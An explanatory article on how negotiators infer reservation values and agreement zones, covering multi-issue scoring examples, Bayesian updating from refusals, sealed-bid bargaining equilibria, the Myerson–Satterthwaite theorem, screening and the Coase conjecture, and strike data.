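# Reservation values and agreement zones in multi-issue bargaining: how they are inferred when acceptable deals are rare

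## Reservation values, agreement zones and what each side knows

A party's reservation value, or limit, is the lowest value at which it would still accept a deal. For a price, that is the most a buyer would pay or the least a seller would take. The agreement zone, also called the zone of possible agreement or ZOPA, is the set of deals that every party whose consent is needed would accept. Negotiators usually keep their limits to themselves, so they have to guess at the zone from offers, refusals and whatever they know of the other side's circumstances. If they guess wrong, they may walk away from a deal that everyone would have taken, or spend weeks looking for one that does not exist.

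The vocabulary comes from several works. Richard Walton and Robert McKersie studied labour talks for *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations* (1965), which separated distributive bargaining, in which one side gains only what the other loses, from integrative bargaining, in which the sides look for terms that serve both. According to Walsh's *A classic negotiation framework, still applicable after 50 years*, McKersie asked to sit in while the United Automobile Workers decided when to push and when to concede. The union refused but agreed to debrief him after each meeting. Roger Fisher and William Ury's *Getting to Yes* (1981) popularised the idea that a negotiator should judge any offer against what happens without a deal. Howard Raiffa's *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982) added game theory, decision analysis and simulated negotiations with hundreds of participants, according to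 the synopsis at the bookseller Powell's. John Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967) showed how to analyse games whose players do not know each other's payoffs.

### A single price

Suppose a supplier and a buyer are negotiating only the price of a batch of pumps. Each has an outside option, meaning what it gets if the talks fail. Another customer has promised the supplier 600 euros for the batch, and the buyer can get equivalent pumps elsewhere for 800. Ignoring trouble and delay, the supplier's limit is 600, the buyer's is 800, and the agreement zone is every price from 600 to 800.

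The width of that zone, 200 euros, is the gains from trade, the total value the deal creates above the parties' reservation values. The price only determines how they split it. At 720, the supplier gets 120 and the buyer gets 80. If the buyer finds a rival selling at 550, its limit falls to 550, and no price suits both. Rowe, in *More Terms in Negotiation*, a course sheet from MIT, describes the bargaining range in such a case as negative, and there will be no settlement unless at least one party changes its limit.

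A party's reservation value is set by its best outside option, which Fisher and Ury call the BATNA, or "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Sebenius (2016) objects in *BATNAs in Negotiation* that the usual definitions make the BATNA sound like something a party can do alone, without negotiating, when it is often a deal with somebody else. The parties also often have to keep dealing with each other after a failed round, as a longshoremen's union and the West Coast shippers do, so the best alternative to today's offer may be to refuse it and keep talking. Sebenius's rule is that the least a party should accept is the expected value of whatever would follow its refusal.

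A limit can itself be an estimate. If the supplier had no firm promise, but an even chance of selling the pumps for 700 and an even chance of 500, its expected price elsewhere would still be 600. If finding that other customer cost 20 in time and travel, its limit would be 580. In *Optimal Search in Negotiation Analysis*, Lax (1985) derives a seller's limit from what it can expect by searching further, net of the cost of the search. Limits can also move during the talks, as when a judge rules on a preliminary motion while the two sides are negotiating a settlement. A limit inferred from last week's offers may therefore no longer apply.

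### Several issues at once

Negotiations over a single item are rare, according to McGraw Hill's *Chapter Summary*, from a negotiation textbook. Fells (1998), in *Overcoming the Dilemmas in Walton and McKersie's Mixed Bargaining Strategy*, recalls Walton and McKersie's similar observation that few labour negotiations have anything other than a mixed agenda, with both conflict and room for joint gain.

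Let the supplier and the buyer settle three issues, then: price, delivery and warranty. An issue is one matter to be settled, with a list of possible options, and a deal picks one option for every issue. Each party has a score function, the private points it gives to each option. Written as supplier/buyer, the points are:

- Price: high 50/0, middle 25/20, low 0/40.
- Delivery: slow 20/0, medium 10/20, fast 0/40.
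- Warranty: short 30/0, long 0/20.

A deal's value to a party is the sum of its points. Three prices, three delivery speeds and two warranties make 18 deals:

| Delivery, warranty | High price | Middle price | Low price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, short | 100/0 | 75/20 | **50/40** |
| Slow, long | 70/20 | 45/40 | 20/60 |
| Medium, short | 90/20 | **65/40** | 40/60 |
| Medium, long | **60/40** | 35/60 | 10/80 |
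| Fast, short | **80/40** | **55/60** | 30/80 |
| Fast, long | **50/60** | 25/80 | 0/100 |

Research on negotiating software uses the same structure with different scaling. In *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025), each agent has a weight for every issue, the weights sum to one, and a separate function rates the options within an issue from 0 to 1. With this scaling, the supplier's weights are 0.5 for price, 0.2 for delivery and 0.3 for warranty, and the buyer's are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

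Adding up points is a simplification, because the value of one choice can depend strongly on another. The buyer might care about a long warranty only if the pumps arrive late, for example. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) deals with such cases. Some terms are also deal breakers, which no number of points elsewhere can make up for. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a set of negotiation exercises for people and language models, gives these a value of minus infinity.

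A party's acceptance set is {d : v(d) ≥ r}, the set of deals whose value to the party, v(d), is at least its reservation value, r. The agreement zone is the overlap of the parties' acceptance sets, and a deal inside it is a feasible deal. Suppose the supplier's reservation value is 50 points and the buyer's is 40. The supplier would accept ten of the 18 deals and the buyer 14, and the six in bold are acceptable to both.

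The words "at least" in that definition affect which deals count. Zhu and colleagues count a deal as inside the zone only if each party strictly prefers it to walking away. Their rule excludes five of the six bold deals, because each leaves at least one party exactly at its limit. The only deal left is middle price, fast delivery and short warranty.

A feasible deal can also be a poor one. Low price, slow delivery and short warranty (50/40) leaves both parties exactly as well off as no deal, while middle price, fast delivery and short warranty (55/60) is better for both. In a study by Zhu and colleagues, 23 pairs of business school students negotiated a job offer with several issues and captured on average 87% of the available joint gain.

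### Gaps in the zone

When price is the only issue, two numbers describe the whole zone, because if 620 and 780 both lie in it, so does every price between them. Among the 18 deals, the price that works changes with the other terms. Only the low price works with slow delivery and a short warranty, only the middle price works with medium delivery and a short warranty, and only the high price works with medium delivery and a long warranty. The supplier's limit is in points, so the lowest price it would take depends on the delivery and warranty terms.

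The agreement zone has gaps even when deals are ranked by their value to the supplier. The deal worth 80 to the supplier is feasible, the deals worth 75 and 70 are not (each leaves the buyer with 20), and the deal worth 65 is. The deal with a low price, slow delivery and a short warranty is isolated, because changing any one term puts either the supplier or the buyer below its limit. Two negotiators who started there and changed one term at a time would conclude that no other agreement was possible, even though five other deals are feasible.

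Small changes in the limits can remove most of the agreement zone. Because the buyer's points come in steps of 20, a buyer with a limit of 41 is as demanding as one with a limit of 60. Raising the buyer's limit from 40 to 41 therefore cuts the feasible deals from six to two. With limits of 55 for the supplier and 60 for the buyer, only the deal with a middle price, fast delivery and a short warranty is left. Raising the supplier's limit to 56 leaves no feasible deals.

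The agreement zone is empty when both reservation values are 60, though neither side need be unreasonable. The supplier would still accept seven of the 18 deals and the buyer nine. But terms that are better for one side are mostly worse for the other, so the two sets of acceptable deals overlap in few deals, if any. A deal with a high price, fast delivery and a short warranty is worth 120 points in total, enough for 60 each, but it gives the supplier 80 and the buyer 40. They could agree on it if the supplier could also pay the buyer an amount of cash that both valued at 20 points, but the listed options don't allow that.

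### Three things a negotiator does not know

The buyer, whose limit is 60, knows its own points and can list the nine deals it would accept. There are three things it doesn't know about the supplier, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

One part is the supplier's limit. According to the McGraw Hill summary, negotiators soon learn the other party's opening and target positions, but usually don't learn the point beyond which it will not go until late in the talks. If the buyer lacked only this limit, its problem would be small. Knowing the supplier's points, it could see that the best of its nine deals for the supplier is middle price, fast delivery and short warranty, worth 55 points to the supplier. It would then need to know only whether the supplier's limit is above 55, which one honest answer to one proposal would settle.

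Another part is the supplier's priorities, meaning how many points it gives to each option. A buyer who knew that the supplier's limit was 55 points, but not its priorities, could not tell which of the nine deals meet that limit and might try them all. The buyer can learn more about the supplier's priorities than about its limit from the supplier's offers, because the supplier can show what it cares about most without offering a deal close to its limit.

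Neither side can tell from its own limit and priorities whether any feasible deal exists, because that also depends on the other side's. Suppose the buyer proposes its nine deals one by one, leaving the one with a middle price, fast delivery and a short warranty until last. If the supplier's limit is 55, it refuses the first eight and accepts the ninth. If its limit is 60, it refuses all nine. After eight refusals, the buyer can't tell which limit the supplier has. Giving up at that point would miss the only feasible deal if the limit is 55, but save both sides time if it is 60. Zhu and colleagues treat walking away as a skill in its own right, and screened language models partly with an exercise in which the agreement zone is empty and the right result is no deal.

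### Beliefs about limits, and one honest refusal

A party's limit and score function are private information, known only to that party. The other side would naturally estimate them, but Harsanyi saw that these estimates require further estimates. The buyer's offer depends on what it believes about the supplier's payoffs, on what it thinks the supplier believes about the buyer's payoffs, on what it thinks the supplier thinks the buyer believes, and so on. Harsanyi blamed this "infinite regress in reciprocal expectations" for the theory's slow progress until then.

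Harsanyi's solution was to replace the original situation with an equivalent one. Before play begins, chance draws each party's characteristics from a probability distribution that everyone knows. Each party then sees its own draw but not the other's. The supplier's draw would be its limit and its points. Each side's beliefs about the other, and about the other's beliefs, follow from the shared distribution. This requires assuming that the parties' beliefs all derive from the same distribution. Harsanyi also extended the theory to players whose beliefs do not fit together in this way, which may well be the case for two firms meeting for the first time.

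Once there is a starting distribution, observations can revise it. The probabilities a party gives to the other side's possible limits before it sees an offer or reply are its prior, and those it holds afterwards are its posterior. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(limit | refusal) = P(refusal | limit) × P(limit) / P(refusal)

Suppose the buyer knows how many points each deal is worth to the supplier, and thinks the supplier's limit is equally likely to lie anywhere from 20 to 70. The buyer opens with low price, fast delivery and short warranty, a deal worth 80 points to itself and 30 to the supplier. The supplier refuses. If the refusal is honest, meaning that the supplier refuses exactly when a deal is worth less to it than its limit, then its limit must be above 30. The prior probability of a refusal was 40/50, or 0.8, and dividing by it raises the density on the remaining limits from 1/50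 to 1/40 per point. The posterior is still uniform, now from 30 to 70.

For a buyer with a limit of 60, a feasible deal exists only if the supplier's limit is 55 or less. The refusal lowers the chance of that from 70% (35 in 50) to 62.5% (25 in 40). The buyer learns little from it because most suppliers would have refused such a demanding offer. If the buyer then proposes middle price, fast delivery and short warranty, and the supplier honestly refuses again, the range for the supplier's limit shrinks to 55–70 and the chance of a feasible deal drops to zero.

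That calculation assumed that the buyer knew exactly how many points each deal was worth to the supplier. Without that knowledge, the first refusal could equally mean that the deal was worth less to the supplier than the buyer supposed, and the buyer would have to revise its estimates of the supplier's limit and priorities together. The calculation also assumed that the supplier answered honestly. A supplier with a limit of 25 might turn down 30 points in the hope of a better offer, which Sebenius calls a "tactical no", and the buyer would then wrongly rule out the true limit.

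## Two sealed bids for one item

A supplier that refuses tactically is harder to read than one that answers honestly, but an observer can still learn something by working out how much the supplier gains by hiding its limit. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson, 1983) analyses the simplest setting for this, in which the buyer and seller of a single item each write down one price without seeing the other's. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise the seller keeps the item and the game ends.

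Let b be the buyer's limit and s the seller's limit. In the standard version, b and s are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and each party sees only its own limit. Half of all pairs then have an agreement zone.

If both parties wrote down their true limits, all of those pairs would trade. But a buyer can expect to gain more by bidding below their limit. If a buyer with a limit of 0.8 faces an honest seller, a bid of 0.8 wins the item 80% of the time at an average price of 0.6, for an expected gain of 0.16. A bid of 0.53 wins only 53% of the time, but the average price falls to 0.4 and the expected gain rises to 0.21. Sellers have the same reason to ask for more than their limit.

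### The linear equilibrium

In an equilibrium, each party's bidding rule is the best reply to the other's. In one equilibrium, both rules are straight lines, and we can find them with a little algebra.

Suppose the seller's asks run evenly from a lowest ask L up to L + k. A buyer who bids x trades with probability (x − L)/k. The asks that it beats average (x + L)/2, so the price, midway between the ask and x, averages (3x + L)/4. The buyer's expected gain is

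(b − (3x + L)/4) × (x − L)/k

A higher bid makes a deal more likely but raises the price the buyer pays. The buyer's expected gain is greatest where its derivative with respect to x is zero, at x = 2b/3 + L/3. By the same reasoning, a seller who faces bids distributed uniformly up to a highest bid H should ask 2s/3 + H/3.

The two rules also have to fit each other. The lowest ask comes from a seller with a limit of 0, so L = H/3. The highest bid comes from a buyer with a limit of 1, so H = 2/3 + L/3. Solving the pair gives L = 1/4 and H = 3/4, and the rules become:

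- the buyer bids 2b/3 + 1/12;
- the seller asks 2s/3 + 1/4.

For a buyer with a limit below 1/4, the formula gives a bid above the limit. The buyer loses nothing, because the bid is still below 1/4 and no seller asks less than that, so the buyer never trades.

The bid reaches the ask only if b − s ≥ 1/4. Suppose limits in the pump deal from the previous section run from 0 to 1,000 euros instead of 0 to 1. The supplier, with a limit of 600, asks 650. The buyer, with a limit of 800, bids about 617. They don't trade, although any price from 600 to 800 would have suited them both.

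Trade happens with probability 9/32, about 28%, compared with 50% under honest bidding. So 7/16 of the pairs with an agreement zone, or 44%, fail to trade. The gap between the limits averages 0.12 in these pairs and 0.5 in the pairs that trade, so the loss is smaller when measured in value. Expected gains from trade are 9/64 out of a possible 1/6, or 84.4%.

### Other equilibria

Suppose everybody expects the price to be 1/2. Buyers with limits of at least 1/2 bid 1/2, and the rest bid 0. Sellers with limits of at most 1/2 ask 1/2, and the rest ask 1. Nobody gains by departing from this, since a buyer who bids more than 1/2 only pays more and one who bids less gets nothing. The same holds for any other price between 0 and 1. In another equilibrium, all buyers bid 0, all sellers ask 1, and no one trades.

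*Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes two infinite families of equilibria, one with smooth bidding rules and one with stepwise rules. Their efficiency ranges from zero to the highest that any equilibrium can reach. The paper calls this discouraging for practical use of the mechanism, unless real bargainers happen to use linear bidding rules.

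| How the parties bid | They trade when | Share of agreement zones that end in a deal | Share of gains realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honestly (not an equilibrium) | b ≥ s | 100% | 100% |
| Linear equilibrium | b − s ≥ 1/4 | 56% | 84% |
| Single expected price of 1/2 | b ≥ 1/2 ≥ s | 50% | 75% |
| Each replies to an honest opponent (not an equilibrium) | b − s ≥ 1/2 | 25% | 50% |
| Buyers bid 0, sellers ask 1 | never | 0% | 0% |

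### Reading a limit off a bid

An observer who knows that both parties play the linear equilibrium can calculate their limits from their offers. A buyer who bids x has a limit of 3x/2 − 1/8, and a seller who asks y has a limit of 3y/2 − 3/8. For the pumps, the bid of 617 implies a buyer's limit of 800 and the ask of 650 implies a seller's limit of 600, so the two firms failed to trade despite an agreement zone 200 euros wide.

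A mediator could not use this to rescue the deal. If the parties knew before bidding that the mediator would invert their bids and complete any deal it found, they would shade their bids differently, and the formulas would no longer hold.

Inverting the bids also fails to identify some limits exactly when everyone plays as predicted. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* (Parco and Murphy, 2012) gives the equilibrium for a seller's limit between 0 and 100 and a buyer's between 0 and 200. Every buyer with a limit above 150 bids 116.67, because that is enough to secure a deal even at the highest ask. An observer who sees a bid of 116.67 can infer only that the limit is 150 or more. The observer learns even less in the single-price equilibrium, where a bid of 1/2 shows only that the limit is in the upper half of the range.

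The larger problem is that people may not shade as predicted. Sopher and Sopher (2012), in *An Experiment on Partnership Protocols for Bilateral Trade with Incomplete Information*, ran the game with limits from 0 to 100. In the basic version, 18 subjects played 49 rounds, with random roles and a random partner each time. Theory predicts that a buyer with limit b will bid 0.67b + 8.33 and a seller with limit s will ask 0.67s + 25. The best-fitting lines were 0.87b − 1.25 for bids and 0.91s + 11.01 for asks. Buyers with high limits bid much closer to their true limits than the equilibrium predicts.

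The equilibrium formula can therefore substantially overstate a buyer's limit when used to infer it from a bid. On the fitted line, a bid of 70 comes from a buyer with a limit of about 82, but the formula gives 92.5. For any bid above 75, the formula gives a limit above 100, which is impossible, and on the fitted line about one buyer in eight bids that much.

Assuming only that buyers bid well against the asks they face, rather than assuming equilibrium, doesn't help much in inferring their limits. The best bid against evenly spread asks always rises with the buyer's limit at a slope of 2/3, whatever the lowest ask is. Given the sellers' fitted line, a buyer with a limit of 80 should have bid about 57, but the fitted bid is 68. To recover limits from such data, an observer would need some bids for which the limits were already known, as the experimenters had.

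### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

The linear equilibrium leaves 15.6% of the gains unrealised. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure can recover all of them. Their theorem covers sealed bids, rounds of haggling, and any procedure a mediator might design. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, cite the theorem as background to their finding that even the strongest language models leave some gains unrealised.

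The theorem assumes one buyer, one seller and one indivisible item. Each party knows its own limit, the two limits are independent, and each can fall anywhere in a known interval, with no gaps. The two intervals overlap. Both parties are risk neutral, so that a sure 50 and an even chance of 100 are worth the same to them. Under those assumptions no procedure can do all of the following:

- be incentive compatible, meaning here that each party does best by reporting its true limit if it expects the other to do so;
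- be voluntary, in that each party, knowing its own limit, expects at least as much from taking part as from staying out;
- run without money from outside;
- produce a trade whenever the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's.

By the revelation principle, it is enough to study procedures in which the parties report their limits honestly, even though the sealed-bid game doesn't reward honest reports. Any equilibrium of any game can be reproduced by such a procedure. The parties tell a mediator their limits, and the mediator works out what each would have bid and carries out the result. Lying to the mediator has the same effect as bidding as though one had a different limit. If a party could gain by doing that, the original bids would not have been an equilibrium.

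The rest of the proof establishes how much a party must earn to report its limit honestly. A buyer with a limit of 0.61 could pretend that its limit was 0.60. It would then trade as often as a 0.60 buyer and pay the same, but each trade would be worth 0.01 more to it. To keep it honest, the procedure must leave it better off than the 0.60 buyer by at least 0.01 times the probability that the 0.60 buyer trades. The same argument applies to each 0.01 increase in the limit, starting from 0.

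If every beneficial trade happens, a buyer with limit t trades with probability t, because that is the chance that the seller's limit is lower. Adding up these probabilities for limits from 0 to b shows that a buyer with limit b must expect a gain of at least b²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. A seller with limit s must expect at least (1 − s)²/2, which also averages 1/6. Together they need 1/3, but the trades create gains of only 1/6, so an outsider would have to supply the other 1/6.

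For other distributions, the shortfall is the integral of (1 − F_b(t)) F_s(t) over the range where the intervals overlap. Here F_b(t) and F_s(t) are the probabilities that the buyer's and the seller's limits are below t. The shortfall is always positive.

The parties can't be paid enough to make every trade, so a workable procedure has to give some up, and it loses the least by giving up those with the narrowest zones. When limits are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average gap in completed trades must be at least 1/2, but the average across all pairs with an agreement zone is only 1/3. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that the best procedure completes a trade exactly when the gap is at least 1/4. The linear equilibrium does the same, so no procedure that meets the conditions can achieve more than 84.4% of the possible gains. A broker who controlled the trade and wanted the largest profit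 would allow only trades with a gap of at least 1/2, which would leave only half of the possible gains.

The impossibility result can fail if one of its conditions is dropped. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example where limits take only a few values. The seller's is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, with each value equally likely. At a fixed price of 2, which either side may refuse, trade happens only when it is beneficial, between a seller at 1 and a buyer at 3. The impossibility returns if even a small probability is spread over the values in between.

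Giving up voluntary participation also makes it possible to complete every beneficial trade without a subsidy. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already found procedures that do this, but a party that knows its limit may expect to lose by joining. Two firms might still sign up before they know their limits.

Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that the value of the item and the value of money simply add up, and find that efficient trade is possible if preferences don't depend too strongly on private information. In their later version, enough risk aversion, or a large enough effect of wealth on what people will pay, can also make efficient trade possible. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists several proofs that the efficiency loss fades as the number of buyers and sellers grows. Settling many issues in one bargain can also reduce the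 loss.

### How people bid

In *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, Radner and Schotter (1989) ran eight experiments on the game. Their subjects captured a large part of the gains from trade, and their bids resembled the linear equilibrium, one of many. *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) followed individuals over 50 rounds each, in settings where theory calls for heavy shading, and again found that bids agreed well with the predicted lines.

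Even if average bids match the equilibrium lines, that doesn't prove that people reason their way to equilibrium. Possajennikov and Saran (2018), in *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players*, point out that a mixture of shallower thinkers would produce the same average. Suppose a quarter of buyers expect asks anywhere from 0 to 1 and bid 2b/3. The other three quarters expect sellers to reason the same way, which makes the lowest ask 1/3, so they bid 2b/3 + 1/9. The average bid is then 2b/3 + 1/12, the same as in equilibrium. An observer who used the equilibrium formula to infer a buyer's value from a single bid would still be slightly wrong about every buyer.

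Sopher and Sopher's subjects shaded their bids less than predicted but captured only 73% of the gains, against the 84% ceiling. If everyone had bid exactly on the fitted lines, the pairs would have captured about 93%. Some bids probably lay far from the lines and prevented valuable trades, though the numbers are rough because there was only one session per version of the game.

Shading is also hard to eliminate. Parco and Murphy tested a bonus, devised by Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour, that pays each party half the difference between the bid and the ask whenever they trade. The buyer then earns its limit minus the seller's ask, and the seller earns the buyer's bid minus its own limit. A party's own number affects only whether there is a deal, so bidding honestly is best whatever the other side does. When limits run from 0 to 1 and both parties bid honestly, the bonus costs an average of 1/6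 per pair, which equals the subsidy in the theorem.

An earlier experiment had found that the bonus raised the number of agreements, but by far less than predicted. Parco and Murphy suspected that the players had not understood the bonus. They recruited forty students for 50 rounds each and told them explicitly that a bid affected the bidder's own earnings only through whether a deal happened, but the students still shaded their bids.

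### Talking before bidding

The theorem's limit on efficiency should still hold when people talk before bidding, because the conversation counts as part of the procedure. Valley, Thompson and colleagues, in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (2002), let players communicate before submitting their bids and found more efficiency than any equilibrium allows, especially when players met face to face. McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman, in *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining*, compared face-to-face talk, written messages and silence in the same kind of game, and also examined how talk helps people do better than predicted.

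Valley and colleagues attribute the improvement to "dyadic" strategies, in which the two players agree on a price and both bid it. If they agree on 0.6, neither gains by bidding anything else. A buyer who bids less, for example, loses the deal, and one who bids more overpays. Players can still deceive each other while they talk, as when a buyer claims a lower limit than its real one. Possajennikov and Saran describe a companion strategy in which both players reveal their limits.

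If players beat the ceiling on efficiency, some of them were more honest or more trusting than their own interest required. In the model in Saran's *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining*, a small proportion of players always tell the truth and say they are keen to trade. Strategic players then use the conversation to show they are tougher, and this is enough to reconcile the theory with the experiments.

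Typed messages helped Sopher and Sopher's subjects less. Those who chatted before learning their limits captured 81% of the gains, while those who chatted afterwards captured 70%, slightly less than the silent group. Subjects revealed some information in the later chats, since bids and asks moved a little with the partner's limit, unlike in the other groups. But buyers and sellers who knew their limits when they chatted also shaded their bids and asks more.

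A formal sharing scheme worked better. In some sessions, both players could opt to split the true gap between their limits equally, which left them no reason to lie. Where players chose before learning their limits, 61% of pairs opted in, and all pairs together captured 87% of the gains. With chat added, they captured 90%. The scheme could beat the ceiling, which applies when limits stay private, because the experimenters revealed both limits after the trade.

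Possajennikov and Saran tested the opposite case, where the theorem doesn't apply. The seller's limit was 10 or 70 and the buyer's was 30 or 90. In one equilibrium, sellers at 10 and buyers at 30 both bid 30, while sellers at 70 and buyers at 90 both bid 70, so every beneficial trade goes through. Subjects did not reach this equilibrium. Talking face to face raised efficiency, but some beneficial trades still failed because a fair number of players misstated their limits and the pair could not agree.

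## A seller who learns a buyer's limit from refused offers

The sealed-bid game ends after one pair of numbers, even when they reveal an agreement zone, but a seller whose price is refused can usually offer a lower one. Each refusal lowers the seller's estimate of what the buyer would pay, a process economists call screening. The buyer knows this and may refuse a price it could afford to get a lower one.

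### Two prices and one refusal

Suppose the seller's cost is zero and the buyer's limit is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The seller names a price and, if the buyer refuses, a second and final one. A gain in the second round is worth d times the same gain in the first, with d between 0 and 1. An agreement zone almost always exists, so nearly every failure to trade is a missed deal.

Buyers whose limits are above some cut-off accept the first price, and the rest refuse it. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Jean Tirole proved in 1985 that buyers always split this way when the side without private information makes all the offers. Waiting reduces every buyer's gain by the same fraction, so buyers with high limits lose the most by it.

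Call the cut-off c. After a refusal the seller knows that the limit lies between 0 and c, and its best final price is c/2. A buyer exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between paying the first price, p, and waiting:

c − p = d(c − c/2), so p = c(2 − d)/2

The seller sells at the first price with probability 1 − c and at the second with probability c/2. Its expected revenue is

c(1 − c)(2 − d)/2 + dc²/4

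The seller's expected payoff is greatest when the cut-off is c = (2 − d)/(4 − 3d). The first price is then (2 − d)²/(2(4 − 3d)), and the second is c/2.

When d = 0.9, the cut-off is about 0.85, the first price is 0.47, and the second price is 0.42. About 15% of buyers accept the first price, 42% accept the second, and 42% never buy.

Some buyers refuse the first price, 0.47, even though their limits are above it. A buyer with a limit of 0.8 refuses because a gain of 0.335 now is worth slightly less to it than 0.9 times a gain of 0.377 in the next round. Such buyers make up 45% of those who refuse. A seller who took the refusal to mean that the limit is below 0.47 would next ask 0.23, and would earn about a fifth less from that round than by asking 0.42. If buyers anticipated this mistake, even one with a limit of 1 would refuse the first price and wait for the second.

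How much a seller can learn from a refusal depends on how much is lost by waiting. At d = 0 the naive reading is correct, because nobody gains by holding out. As d approaches 1, the cut-off also approaches 1, and the seller learns almost nothing from a refusal.

### Faster offers

The seller in that example still has the advantage that everybody knows the second price is final. Without a final round, the buyer can always expect the seller to cut the price again. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, a survey by Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), gives a solution for this case with the same evenly spread limits. The first price is [√(1 − d) − (1 − d)]/d, and the buyer's indifference condition then puts the first cut-off at 1/(1 + √(1 − d)). After each refusal, the price and the cut-off shrink by the same proportion.

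| Seller's situation | First price | A refusal shows the limit is below | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One final offer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Two rounds, d = 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| No final round, d = 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| No final round, weekly offers, 10% yearly interest | 0.042 | 0.96 | 0.021 |
| No final round, daily offers, 10% yearly interest | 0.016 | 0.98 | 0.008 |

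If the seller makes an offer each week, a buyer who refuses a price of 0.042 may still have a limit of 0.95. The seller would need about a year of refusals to lower its upper bound on the buyer's limit to 0.11.

Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that a monopolist selling a durable good would lose its market power if it could change its price often enough. Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson (1985), in *Foundation of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture*, illustrate the problem with a supplier who pumps mineral water at no cost and can change the price at will. The supplier can't charge each customer nearly their full limit by quickly lowering the price, because customers know that a lower price is moments away and don't buy until the price is close to the lowest limit among them.

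In one example, half the buyers have a limit of 3 and half a limit of 1. The seller's first price is 3 − 2d, where d is the discount factor per round, and every buyer with the higher limit accepts it. The second price is 1. The first price is 2 at d = 0.5, 1.2 at d = 0.9 and 1.02 at d = 0.99. Refusing the first price reveals that a buyer's limit is 1, and every buyer ends up with a deal. The seller would earn 1.5 per buyer if it could commit to charging 3 forever. That commitment isn't credible, because once the high-limit buyers have bought, selling to the others at 1 is better than selling nothing.

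The Coase result is robust when even the lowest buyer's limit is clearly above the seller's cost, as in that market. Under mild conditions, the equilibrium is then essentially unique. If limits go down to the seller's cost, as in the table, there are many equilibria. The table's last three rows assume that a buyer's response depends only on the current price.

Lawrence Ausubel and Raymond Deneckere dropped that assumption in 1989. In their construction, the seller opens near 0.5 and lowers the price very slowly. It keeps to this slow path because, if it ever cut faster, buyers would expect it to follow the low-price path from then on. Its revenue can then come close to 0.25 however quickly it can make offers. *Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment* (2025) finds a similarly wide range of possible earnings for a data broker when the lowest buyer valuation is zero. On the slow path,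 the naive seller's reading of a refusal of 0.5 is roughly right, because the price won't fall much soon. But an observer who saw only the refusal could not tell whether the seller was on the slow path or the low-price path.

### Silence as a signal

If the seller's cost is hidden too, the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem implies that some gains from trade must be lost. Cramton (1984), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, studied how this loss arises when the seller makes all the offers and neither side can commit to walking away. A low-cost seller names a price that reveals its cost. A high-cost seller names a price that no buyer would accept, and waits. Waiting is convincing evidence of a high cost because a low-cost seller expects a larger gain and so loses more from delay.

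In Cramton's example, the seller's cost is uniform from 0 to 1, the buyer's limit is uniform from 0.5 to 1.5, and d is 0.75. Sellers with costs below 0.52 reveal them in the first round, those from 0.52 to 0.67 in the second, and those from 0.67 to 0.80 in the third. All sellers have revealed their costs by the fifth round. Every beneficial trade eventually happens in this kind of bargaining, but often late. When both limits run from 0 to 1, it loses at least 32% of the gains from trade, compared with 16% under the best sealed-bid procedure.

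The equilibrium also breaks down when offers come quickly. A seller who reveals a low cost then earns almost nothing, for the reason Coase gave, so low-cost sellers have a strong incentive to pose as high-cost ones. Only extremely long delays would deter them, and Ausubel and Deneckere showed that the chance of timely trade falls towards zero.

Cramton (1992), in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty*, avoided this by letting either side make offers and choose how long to wait before replying. The paper opens with a 1969 news report from Panmunjom, where an American general and his North Korean counterpart sat in silence for four and a half hours while the American waited for the other to propose a recess. In the model, both parties start out silent, and each grows more pessimistic as the other says nothing, until the one with more to gain speaks.

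Suppose both limits are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the seller's is 0.1 and the buyer's is 0.4. When replies can be almost instant, Cramton's formulas have the seller open at 0.40, a price that only buyers with limits of 0.7 or more accept at once. The buyer refuses and stays silent until delay has halved the value of a deal. It then offers 0.25, midway between the two limits, and the seller accepts. An observer who knew the discount rate could calculate the buyer's limit from the length of the silence. At a discount rate of 10% a year, however, the silence lasts almost seven years. Delays of realistic length can reveal the limit this way only where waiting costs much more than interest, as in a strike. Cramton also notes that this equilibrium is one of a continuum.

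### Strikes

In the usual model of a strike, the firm knows how much it can pay and the union does not. A profitable firm settles early at a high wage, and a struggling one endures a strike to prove it can't afford more. Ausubel and colleagues cite *Final Offer*, a documentary about the 1984 talks between the United Auto Workers and General Motors in Canada. In it, a union leader says a month on strike might convince him the company had nothing more to give, but five days would not.

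*Strategic Bargaining Models and Interpretation of Strike Data* (Kennan and Wilson, 1989) compares models of this kind with strikes in Canada and the United States. Strikes occurred in only 10 to 20% of contract negotiations, and the longer a strike had lasted, the less likely it was to end soon. If strikes reveal what firms can pay, longer ones should end in lower wages. Sheena McConnell found that American wages fell by 3% per 100 days of strike, but David Card found no significant relationship.

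The best support comes from Joseph Tracy, who used the volatility of a firm's share price as a proxy for the union's uncertainty about the firm. Strikes were more frequent and longer where volatility was higher. This fits the idea that hidden limits cause strikes, but it doesn't show that anyone could infer a particular firm's limit from the length of its strike.

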